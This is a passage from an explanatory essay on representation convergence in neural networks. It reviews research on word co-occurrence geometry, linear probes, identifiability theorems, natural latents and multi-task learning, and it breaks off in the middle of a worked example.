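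Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the approach to hierarchies. They used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. On average, the co-occurrence of two words fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. The researchers proved that, in a symmetrical tree, this decay produces eigenmodes that divide the words from coarse to fine. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The strength of the modes in the finished embedding follows the same sequence that Saxe and colleagues found in the order of learning.

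To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet. They examined word2vec embeddings and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each possible next token. In both, the strongest directions matched the predicted ones much better than after the researchers shuffled the words. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since any tendency for related words to lie close together would improve the match. But the order of the splits is a more specific prediction.

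The same theory suggests another explanation for an earlier result. Park and colleagues found that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the vector for the broad concept. They argued that this arrangement is useful because it lets a model change a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. But Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from a model built only on co-occurrence. The angles are therefore poor evidence that networks arrange concepts this way because it is useful, though a network could still use an arrangement it got from the data.

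### How far word counts reach in deep models

A large language model does far more than count pairs of words, so some of its concepts might have little to do with such counts. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this possibility on a well-known result from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who had trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the language model Llama-2. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

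Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors, with no language model involved. For a name with several words, he averaged the vectors of the words. He also tried vectors learned for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name. The table gives results on names that the probes had not seen in training. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

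| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical error in place | R² for year of death | Typical error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

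Averaged word vectors accounted for about half of the variation, and article vectors did about as well as Llama-2-7B on dates. The article vectors had an advantage, because a language model has to identify the place or person from the name alone. Llama's typical error on places was still less than a third of the article vectors' error.

Most of Llama's advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predicting every place to be at its country's average position would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, even Llama ordered places poorly. Barenholtz also removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the fixed word vectors. R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on which word vectors were used, whereas removing random directions that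 carried as much variation had almost no effect.

When he left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method predicted that continent's coordinates less accurately than guessing the average would have. This was a hard test, since a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside the range it has seen. But a model with a usable linear map of the world should have passed, and neither Llama-2-7B nor Pythia-2.8B did. Both models date from 2023, and larger ones may do better.

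Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions for emotions that influence its behaviour. Barenholtz tested the same baseline, fixed word vectors, on similar stories that didn't name the character's emotion. The word vectors chose the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story about grief contains many words that often appear near "grief", even if that word is missing. This result weakens the evidence from probes, but not the evidence that changing the directions changes the model's behaviour, because word vectors cannot reproduce that effect.

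Co-occurrence also seems to explain less as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) gave models separate tokens for things in the surroundings and for words in speech, then measured how much the token for a thing helped a model predict the matching word. Early in training, the benefit tracked how often the two tokens had appeared together, but later gains diverged from these counts. The researchers concluded that the models had come to rely on richer features. However, they counted only direct co-occurrences of the matching tokens, and the experiment on months shows how much information can come through other words.

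Fixed vectors also cannot adapt to context. In word embeddings, the months form a circle, but "May" lies off it because it is also a verb. When Gemma receives the word alone, this distortion persists through all its layers. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer. Co-occurrence produces the circle, but the model has to use context to place "May" on it.

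### The same statistics, stored differently

Even when the statistics contain a concept, a network doesn't have to represent it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise which pairs of items in a large web are linked. A network could store each pair separately, as in a lookup table, with unrelated vectors for the items, or it could arrange the vectors so that linked items lie close together. Both methods would reproduce the training pairs.

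The networks learned the spatial arrangement rather than a lookup table, placing items from the same chain of links near one another even if they had never appeared together in training. Limited capacity doesn't explain this, because the networks had room for a lookup table and learned one when the researchers froze the item vectors. Speed of learning doesn't explain it either, since on small webs gradient descent could find a lookup table in two steps, while the spatial arrangement took about 100. In a simpler network, the researchers traced the preference to a spectral bias, a tendency of training to favour the strongest eigenmodes. They regard the cause in larger networks as an open question.

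This result fills a gap in the co-occurrence theory. The data determine which modes are strong, but something in the learning process must make the network organise its representations around them. A lookup table would fit the same pairs without finding any concepts, so the claim that almost any learner would find the same concepts is too strong.

Language models raise a further difficulty. Long passages of text almost never repeat, so a long context usually appears only once, with a single next word, and two such contexts can't become similar by sharing many next words. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, built small artificial languages with this property. In one, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" always led to the label "red circle", and the training treated "red circle" and "red square" as unrelated labels. Existing theory predicted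 that the network would place all the labels equally far apart.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, first grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. With enough capacity and training, they then moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts. So recognisable structure can appear without shared next words, and whether an inspector finds it may depend on when training stopped. But parts of the inputs did repeat: "dark red" and "light red" each appeared with the same four shape labels, so the network could have learned from those pairings that they belong together. The experiment rules out shared next words for whole contexts as the source of the grouping, but it doesn't rule out every kind of pairwise statistic.

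### The world or its writers

Word counts reflect the world only as people write about it. Barenholtz found that the words with vectors closest to those of eastern places included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors of western places were closer to the names of American universities. A probe can therefore predict longitude partly from spelling, which is not directly connected with location. Karkada and colleagues found kinks at the two world wars in the curve of historical years, and attributed them to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those years. The link between "ski" and "December" also depends on where the writers live, since the skiing season in New Zealand begins in the middle of the year.

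Still, many of these habits exist because of facts about the world. People write about skiing in winter because that is when there is snow, and language models trained only on text arrange colours in a wheel. A learner with no human text would have to get the same regularities from somewhere else, so we can't infer from the success of word counts whether it would form the same concepts.

These experiments also do not show that most strong patterns in text are ones people would recognise. The researchers chose the months, the US states and the branches of WordNet before they looked at the modes, and people had already organised those sets of words. When Barenholtz searched the wider vocabulary for words associated with northern places, he found "theorem", "transcript", "xerox" and "caterpillar", and did not try to interpret them.

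## Must a good predictor recover the factors that generated its data?

The months stayed arranged in a circle after the links between them were deleted because a latent factor, the time of year, influences many other words. Some theorists go beyond the co-occurrence explanation and ask whether any learner must recover such factors to predict accurately. If so, people and networks that accurately predict the same world would have to recover the same underlying variables.

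Researchers who study identifiability ask when data can single out one set of latent factors from all the others that would explain it equally well. Those who study natural abstractions, a line of work begun by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, ask which latent variables two learners must share if they make the same predictions.

### Why unlabelled data can't single out the factors

Suppose a program draws pictures of a ball from two independent factors, brightness (z₁) and size (z₂). Each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. We can define two new factors:

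u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ √2

This is a rotation, so u₁² + u₂² equals z₁² + z₂². The probability of a pair of values depends only on that sum, so the new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second program could choose u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them into a brightness and a size, and draw the ball. Both programs would produce the same pictures equally often. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which program made them, even though people have names only for the first program's factors.

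The trick doesn't work for every distribution. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, colour and shape each take the values 1 and −1. Colour plus shape and colour minus shape are not independent, because whenever one is 2 or −2, the other is 0. A learner looking for independent factors could therefore reject the mixture. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, uses this kind of dependence to recover factors that combine linearly in the data.

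But pictures usually depend on their factors in nonlinear ways, and then the clue is no longer enough to recover them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for any set of two or more independent, continuous factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Such factors can always be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new factors that have exactly the same distribution but each depend on every old one.

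For example, suppose that brightness and size are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each scale into a bell curve, rotate the pair as before, and squeeze the results back between 0 and 1. If a ball's brightness and size are both 0.5, its new factors are both 0.5 too. If brightness rises to 0.9 and size stays the same, both new factors rise to about 0.82. The new factors are still independent and evenly spread, but changing brightness alone changes both.

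A disentangled representation encodes separate latent factors along separate directions. The theorem implies that if a representation disentangles the old factors, it thoroughly mixes the new ones. The pictures are the same whichever set of factors generated them, so no method can find the true factors from the pictures alone, however many it uses.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have more helpful structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that a method might find the true factors because something about the data favours them. To do so, the method needs an inductive bias that suits the data, meaning a tendency to pick some solutions over others that are equally good.

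Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had such a bias. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers. They used six methods meant to produce disentangled representations and seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as shape and position. They tried each method with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds.

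The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Without knowing the true factors, the team could not calculate any measure that reliably identified the good runs.

Choosing settings by their past success helped only in familiar conditions. On the same images and measure of disentanglement, a network with the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected one 80.7% of the time. When both the images and the measure changed, this fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

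These results count against the idea that modelling the data well is enough to separate its factors, since even methods designed to separate them often failed. But the autoencoders were trained only on images, while most of the networks in earlier sections learned to predict a label or the next word, and those targets provide extra information to learn from.

### What two networks with the same predictions must share

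Most classifiers and language models calculate their final probabilities in the same way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this to show when two of them must have closely related representations. For an input x and a possible output y, the probability is:

P(y given x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) ÷ (sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all outputs y′)

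Here f(x) is the network's final representation of the input, and g(y) is a list of weights for the output. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If we compare two outputs, such as "cat" and "dog", the sum cancels and leaves:

log(P(cat) ÷ P(dog)) = (g(cat) − g(dog)) · f(x)

If two networks always give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, so the right side must be too. Each comparison between two outputs therefore gives one equation linking the two representations. If a representation contains M numbers, M sufficiently different comparisons are enough to calculate one network's representation from the other's:

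f₁(x) = A × f₂(x)

The matrix A is the same for every input, so the two representations differ only by a linear transformation.

The proof requires at least M + 1 possible outputs with sufficiently varied weights, where M is the number of values in the representation. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Language models usually meet it easily because they have many more possible tokens than values in their representations. Some well-known image classifiers can't meet it. For example, ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photographs has 2,048 values in its final representation but only 1,000 possible classes.

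The team compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using linear transformations to align the representations of each pair of models. The representations matched much better in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This fits the theorem, which applies only to the last layer, although the four models have representations of different sizes and don't make identical predictions. In a separate test on small images, networks' representations also became more similar, up to a linear transformation, as the amount of data and the size of the networks increased.

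Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem guarantees nothing about networks whose predictions are only close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models that make close predictions but have very different, nonlinearly related representations. *All or None* (2024) drops the requirements for equal size and diverse outputs, but proves only a looser kind of equivalence between the models.

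Even where the theorem holds, it concerns whether two networks agree with each other, not whether they recover the factors behind the data. Of the two networks for coloured shapes, one has separate neurons for colour and shape and the other has neurons that mix them, yet they differ only by a linear transformation of the kind the theorem allows.

### From agreement to the true factors

Theorists have to assume something about how the data arose to connect a representation with the true factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that every class of picture has a centre v in a space of latent factors. The factors z of each picture in the class are scattered around v with a probability proportional to exp(κ × v · z), where a larger κ means tighter clusters. An unknown process then turns the factors into a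 picture, and no two sets of factors give the same picture.

If all the classes are equally common, these assumptions lead to:

log(P(cat) ÷ P(dog)) = κ × (v(cat) − v(dog)) · z

This has the same form as the equation for a network, with the true factors z in place of the representation f(x). The process that made the data can therefore take the place of one of the two networks in Roeder and colleagues' argument. Reizinger and colleagues proved that a classifier with the lowest possible loss recovers the latent factors up to a linear transformation, if the class centres are numerous and varied enough. The labels don't have to be meaningful, since the result also holds when each training picture and slightly altered copies of it form a separate class.

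In simulations, the team measured how well a linear readout of the classifier's representation recovered the factors. On the scale below, 1 is perfect.

| Simulated data | R² for the latent factors |
|---|---|
| 5 factors | 0.998 |
| 10 factors | 0.972 |
| 20 factors | 0.821 |
| 5 factors, tight clusters | 0.655 |
| 5 factors, a distribution that breaks the assumptions | 0.854 |

The first four rows satisfy the assumptions, but recovery is much worse with 20 factors or tight clusters. The theorem describes the best possible classifier, and training on limited data can produce a much worse one.

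Tight clusters may be a particular problem because the argument relies on classes that overlap. A picture halfway between two classes has intermediate probabilities, and the classifier must track the picture's factors to get those probabilities right. When every label is almost certain, the probabilities contain little information about how one picture of a beagle differs from another. This would fit the drift towards equally spaced labels that Zhao and colleagues saw in their artificial languages.

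Still, ordinary classifiers retain more information than they need to predict their labels. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to name the category of objects in computer-generated scenes, then read out other properties from the networks. For object size, the readout had a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the raw pixels. Results were weaker on photographs of a real scene, where the correlations for the object's two position coordinates were 0.83 and 0.71. The team left out cyclic factors, such as orientation, because networks may represent them along a curve.

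### Predicting the next word

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extended this kind of argument to language models. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both a passage and the word that follows it. A concept might be the passage's topic or its sentiment, and the concepts can depend on one another in any way. In the last layer of a model that predicts perfectly, the representation is then approximately:

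f(x) ≈ A × (list of log P(c given x) for every combination c of concept values) + b

A and b are the same for every passage. P(c given x), called the posterior probability of c, is how likely that combination is after reading the passage.

This would explain why concepts often behave like directions. Suppose one passage is 99% likely to be in French and another, otherwise identical, is 1% likely to be. The logarithm of the odds is about 4.6 for the first and −4.6 for the second. Switching the language changes the same entries of the list by the same amounts whatever the passages are about, so it moves the representation in the same direction. A linear probe can then detect the language, and adding the direction to another passage's representation should make the model treat that passage as French.

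The result requires several conditions besides perfect prediction and diverse outputs. A passage and its next word together must almost determine the value of every concept. The words used in the proof must also differ very little in what they reveal about the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend this by noting that a word usually reflects only a few concepts and that many words can express the same one. But words such as "skiing" and "inflation" reveal quite different topics, and the proof needs thousands of words that have varied weights but reveal nearly the same things, which seems hard to satisfy.

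The representation is also far too small for anyone to recover the whole list from it. Just 20 yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, but a typical representation has a few thousand numbers, so the matrix A must merge most of the combinations.

The experiments test consequences of the theorem, not the theorem itself. In simulated data, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables to reveal them. For real language models, the researchers took 27 pairs of expressions, each pair differing in one concept, and compared the direction between the expressions in each pair with the weights of a probe trained on the same concept. As predicted, probes in models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families aligned with their own concept's direction and hardly at all with the others.

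This is only weak support. The probes learned from the same pairs that supplied the directions, so a good match was likely. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular, which would explain most of the low values between different concepts.

In a follow-up, *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the mixture. They assume that the passage alone almost determines every concept, which lets them replace the list of combinations with one that lists each concept separately. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, the new list has 40 entries instead of about a million. Even so, many different sets of concepts could produce the same representations.

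To choose among them, the team added a preference for explanations in which only a few concepts apply to each passage. They applied it to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, because a logarithm of 0 means that a concept certainly applies. They built 12 versions of the method and report better results than sparse autoencoders on tests that included 113 data sets. But the preference is an assumption about the world, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect. Predicting the next word may narrow the possibilities to linear mixtures of concepts, but picking out one concept from a mixture requires something else.

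All these results also concern only the last layer, whose representation the model uses directly to compute the output probabilities. They imply nothing about neurons in the middle layers of InceptionV1 or the MLP neurons of language models, where researchers have found many of the concepts that people recognise.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth observes that most details of one part of the world never affect distant parts. A mouse fleeing from a cat gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, but it does need to track the cat's position and direction. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most things have compact summaries like these, and that many kinds of learner come to use the same ones.

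In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) split the claim that learners share abstractions into separate claims, including that most learners use the same small set of abstractions and that this set is roughly discrete. For a gear, the set would include the speed of rotation and the temperature, but not three times the speed plus twice the temperature. They also distinguish the claim that any sufficiently general learner could acquire all of these abstractions from the claim that people and today's networks actually use them.

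The most precise version of the theory comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Suppose that we divide some data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know L, the parts tell us nothing more about each other, so P(X₁ and X₂ given L) = P(X₁ given L) × P(X₂ given L).
- Redundancy: we can work out L from either part alone, so leaving out the other part loses nothing about it.

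For data with many parts, a looser version of redundancy requires only that we can still recover L when any one part is missing.

A biased coin shows how the conditions work. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, but we don't know this, and we flip it in two batches of 1,000. If somebody told us the bias, the first batch would no longer help us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The proportion of heads in each batch typically differs from the bias by about √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 0.014. We can therefore estimate the bias to within a few percentage points from either batch alone, so it approximately satisfies redundancy too.

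Whether redundancy holds in the strict sense depends on how we divide the data. It would fail if each part were a single flip, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

The side that came up more often is a simpler variable. We can nearly always tell which side it is from either batch alone, so it is redundant. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because if we know only that heads came up more often, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should still make us expect about 900 in the second.

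### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but the two variables may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out hers, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

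The exact case has a short proof. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two parts are independent. If Alice's variable is natural, she can calculate it from either part, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities always agree only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

In the proof of the other direction, Bob takes all of X₁ as his variable, which also satisfies mediation. It must then be possible to work out Alice's variable from X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so it must be possible to work out her variable from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

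If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the results. In the coin example, if every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about twice this uncertainty, or 0.12 bits.

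This result is more general than those about classifiers and language models, because it doesn't depend on how the learners calculate their predictions. But it guarantees less about what someone inspecting a learner would find. If Bob memorises all of X₁, he has everything needed to work out Alice's variable, but he may not represent it in a form that a linear probe could read.

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal arguments, neither of them a theorem about training, that learners will tend to represent natural latents more directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that captures everything the parts share, so it suits a learner that can pass on only a limited amount of information. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a learner that can't rely on any single input.

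### Objections to natural abstractions

A natural latent may not exist. Siblings' heights are correlated because siblings share genes and an upbringing, but we can't work out those causes from one sibling's height. The causes satisfy mediation but fail redundancy, so a learner could explain the correlation in several ways that can't be translated into one another.

Whether a natural latent exists depends on how we divide the data into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint reveals the side, and the information is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. *Natural Latents* avoids the problem by assuming that both learners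 divide the data in the same way, usually into parts separate in space or time.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the division into parts comes from the world itself, because objects mostly affect what is near them and a learner's senses take in one region at a time. This is plausible for cameras and eyes, but it is less clear what the natural parts of a text are. *Abstractions are not Natural* is part of a wider debate about whether abstractions depend on the observer.

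Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theory measures only how much information a variable contains, not how hard it is to extract. Good encryption preserves a message but makes it useless to anyone without the key. If a network scrambled a human concept in this way, the concept would still count as shared under the theory. The newer theorem has the same weakness because it guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anybody could find it or carry it out.

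Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that evidence was missing. In 2023, the mathematics mostly described infinite limits, such as what remains of a signal at an infinite distance, where noise would hide even the speed of a gear. The error bounds of 2025 partly fix this. But no theorem showed that learners converge on the same abstractions, or that the abstractions are discrete or compact, and the newer paper doesn't prove these claims either. Chan, Lang and Jenner found few experiments designed to test the theory, although they counted some results from elsewhere in its favour, such as the discovery of human chess concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

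A review published alongside their article adds that a claim about what all minds learn should draw on the theory of learning, including how much data and computation different abstractions require. This objection may matter more than the others for explaining neural networks, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners already make the same predictions. A real network has to learn its predictions by gradient descent, and it may stop at a shortcut that another learner doesn't use.

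### Whether the factors have to be human ones

Neither group of theorems refers to people. Liu and colleagues call their latent variables human-interpretable concepts, and *Concept Component Analysis* makes this part of the definition, but the proofs don't depend on the variables being interpretable. The make of the camera that took a photograph is also a latent factor, and a classifier that recovered it would satisfy the same equations.

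Statisticians have met this problem in factor analysis, which explains correlations between measurements, such as test scores, by a few hidden factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that researchers tend to choose names for these factors and then treat them as real things. "Verbal ability", for example, might be no more than shorthand for the fact that scores on certain tests rise and fall together. Everitt accepted that such factors can still be useful.

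The natural abstraction hypothesis provides a better answer because it applies to people as well as networks. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children can learn a word from a handful of examples, and infer that the children must already have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. If many words name natural latents, and a network predicts the same parts of the world as well as people do, then the network must contain the information that those words express.

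But many everyday words depend on a threshold along a scale. The bias of a coin is approximately a natural latent, whereas calling a coin "unfair" requires someone to decide how much bias is too much. Like the side that came up more often, such a category discards information that the two batches share, so it fails mediation. A network that has learned the bias has the information needed to apply the category, but no reason to use the same threshold as people.

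There may also be natural latents that people have never named. Chan, Lang and Jenner compare this with a person who has never seen snow but would pick up the concept quickly after seeing it. On that view, people could learn a network's unfamiliar concepts too. The three make an exception for a much larger system, which might track its surroundings in more detail than a human mind can hold.

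## Does training on many tasks pull concepts apart?

A network that has to answer only one question about its inputs can discard any information it doesn't need for the answer. For example, a network that judges whether a piece of fruit is worth buying can combine ripeness and size into a single score without keeping either one. If it also has to judge whether the fruit will keep for a week and whether it will fit in a lunchbox, that score isn't enough, because the answers depend on ripeness and size in different proportions. Huh and colleagues proposed that having to solve many tasks is one reason why networks converge. Researchers have tested whether it also leads networks to represent factors such as ripeness and size separately, mostly using small networks trained on data whose true factors are known.

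### From one task to ten

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) used artificial stimuli, each defined by five numbers called latent factors, much as berries might vary in colour, shape and three other ways. A first network scrambled the five numbers into the activations of 500 neurons, about 4% of which were active for any one stimulus. The activations still contained the factors, but in a tangled form. A linear readout trained on half of the possible stimuli did much worse on the other half.

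A second network received these activations and had to perform several tasks at once, each of which sorted every stimulus into two classes. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of factors with a flat boundary at a random angle, so the correct class depended on a weighted sum of all five factors rather than on colour or shape alone.

The researchers then tested whether the network's last layer before its output held an abstract representation. In such a representation, a linear readout of one factor, learned on some combinations of the other factors, still works on unseen combinations. For one measure, they trained a linear classifier on a new task using stimuli from half of the factor space, then tested it on the other half. For a stricter measure, they did the same with a linear regression trained to predict the factors' exact values.

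With one training task, the representation collapsed almost to a line. With two, it was roughly a plane that preserved two mixtures of the factors, and with ten it recovered most of the structure of all five. The classifier passed 90% accuracy with 8 tasks, and the regression passed an R² of 0.8 with 9. The representation encoded how large each factor was, even though the network was trained only on yes-or-no answers.

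The result also held when the tasks gave less information, though the network sometimes needed more of them:

| Kind of task | Tasks needed for 90% accuracy | Tasks needed for an R² of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of equal size | 8 | 9 |
| Classes of unequal size | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only half of the stimuli | 14 | 14 |
| Each training example has the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

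Johnston and Fusi explain this by looking at how the correct answers are related. In a simplified version of their network, training pulls the representation towards a linear transformation of the answers to all the tasks. If the boundaries of two tasks meet at an angle θ, measured in radians between the directions perpendicular to them, the correlation between their answers is:

correlation = 1 − (2 × θ ÷ π)

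When the boundaries of two tasks are at an angle θ, the weighted sums behind the tasks have a correlation of cos θ. At 60 degrees this is 0.5, while the correlation between the yes-or-no answers is 1/3. Random boundaries in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and there the correlation between the answers is always about 2/π times the correlation between the sums. The answers therefore have nearly the same pattern of correlations as the sums. With 100 tasks and five factors, the 100 answers vary mainly along five directions, so a representation built to produce them will be mostly a five-dimensional copy of the factors.

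This argument fails if the tasks are unrelated. The researchers tested this by dividing each factor's range into two or three parts, which split the factor space into 32 or 243 cells. For each task, they assigned every cell at random to one of two classes. The factors still determined every answer, but the answers to different tasks were hardly correlated. Networks trained only on these tasks did not form a strongly abstract representation of the factors. Networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks and more than 45 random ones did form one, so the related tasks can be a minority.

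The researchers also used pictures of chairs and simple shapes, which they first passed through a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. That network did not represent properties such as position and size abstractly, but a small network added on top did so after learning several classifications that depended on those properties. Learning to recognise many kinds of object had not been enough, presumably because an object's name rarely depends on where it is in the picture. Other networks, which learned from rewards instead of correct answers, learned the tasks less reliably but also formed abstract representations with around ten tasks.

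### Keeping the factors without separating them

In an earlier study, *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues used stricter measures and found a much weaker effect. They trained image networks on ten tasks, with shared early layers and separate later layers for each task. To create the tasks, they fed the true factors of each image, such as an object's colour and position, into ten small networks with random weights. Each image network had to predict the ten outputs from the picture alone.

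They compared the shared layers with those of untrained networks and networks trained on just one of the tasks. Their measures give high scores only if each factor has its own coordinate in the representation. The table shows scores on three of these measures for Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Untrained | One task, on average | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
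| How often the steadiest coordinate identifies which factor was held fixed | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Whether each coordinate predicts only one factor | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Whether only one coordinate predicts each factor | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Training on ten tasks gave better scores than training on one for almost every measure and all three sets of images, but most of the scores were low. In another experiment by the same researchers, an autoencoder designed to separate factors scored 0.34 on the second measure in the table.

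Training on many tasks had a much clearer effect on how much information the network kept. Maziarka and colleagues froze the trained networks and taught new ones to redraw the original pictures from the frozen networks' representations. On simple two-dimensional shapes, the error was 36 after training on ten tasks and 326 after training on one, which was slightly worse than the 308 for an untrained network with random weights.

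These results are compatible with those of Johnston and Fusi, whose measures are unaffected by linear mixing. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the network whose neurons held colour plus shape and colour minus shape would score perfectly on Johnston and Fusi's measures and poorly on those of Maziarka and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that training on many tasks makes a network keep the factors in a form that is easy to read linearly, but does little to give each factor its own coordinate.

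It is also unclear whether separating the factors helps a network with its tasks. When Maziarka and colleagues trained the task layers on representations from three kinds of autoencoder, the kind designed to separate factors never gave the lowest error. Training the layers on the true factors instead gave the lowest error on two of the three sets of images, but the highest on the third. If separate factors don't make the tasks easier, there is no obvious reason why training on the tasks would separate the factors.

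### Finding a hidden point from uncertain answers

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that does well on many tasks must represent the factors behind them. The set-up is based on neuroscience experiments in which an animal collects noisy evidence before making a decision. Each trial has a hidden point x, with one coordinate for each of D latent factors. At every time step, a fixed nonlinear function transforms a noisy measurement of x, and the network receives the result as input. The function never turns two different measurements into the same input.

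The network then has to report which side of several boundaries the hidden point is on. Each boundary has a normal c, a direction of length 1 perpendicular to it, and an offset b, which sets its position. The correct answer is yes if:

c · x > b

The theorem concerns an optimal classifier, whose outputs are exactly the right probabilities given the measurements so far. It has three conditions:

- The normals span the factor space, so the point can't move in any direction without changing its distance from at least one boundary.
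- There are at least as many tasks as factors.
- The measurements contain some noise.

If these conditions hold, the classifier's internal state must contain the best available estimate of the hidden point. This estimate, μ, is the average of the measurements before they were scrambled.

The proof begins with the uncertainty that remains after t measurements. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of σ, and no position was more likely than another beforehand, the possible positions form a round cloud centred on μ. The cloud has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √t in every direction. Because it is round, the share of it on the yes side of a boundary depends only on k, the distance from the boundary to μ, which is negative on the no side:

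probability of yes = Φ(k ÷ (σ ÷ √t))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It always increases with z, so we can reverse the calculation:

k = (σ ÷ √t) × Φ⁻¹(probability of yes)

Each probability therefore encodes a distance to a boundary. Enough distances fix the position of μ, much as a phone's distances from several masts fix its location. If C is a matrix with one normal in each row, and k and b now list all the distances and offsets, the position is:

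μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ (k + b)

The scrambling makes no difference to this result. It destroys no information, so the correct probabilities are the same with or without it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two factors, the estimate μ is (0.2, −0.1), and four measurements with a noise of 0.2 give σ ÷ √t = 0.1. Three boundaries pass through the origin, so their offsets are all 0.

| Normal | Distance k | k ÷ 0.1 | Probability of yes |
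|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | −1 | 0.16 |
| (1, 1) ÷ √2 | 0.071 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

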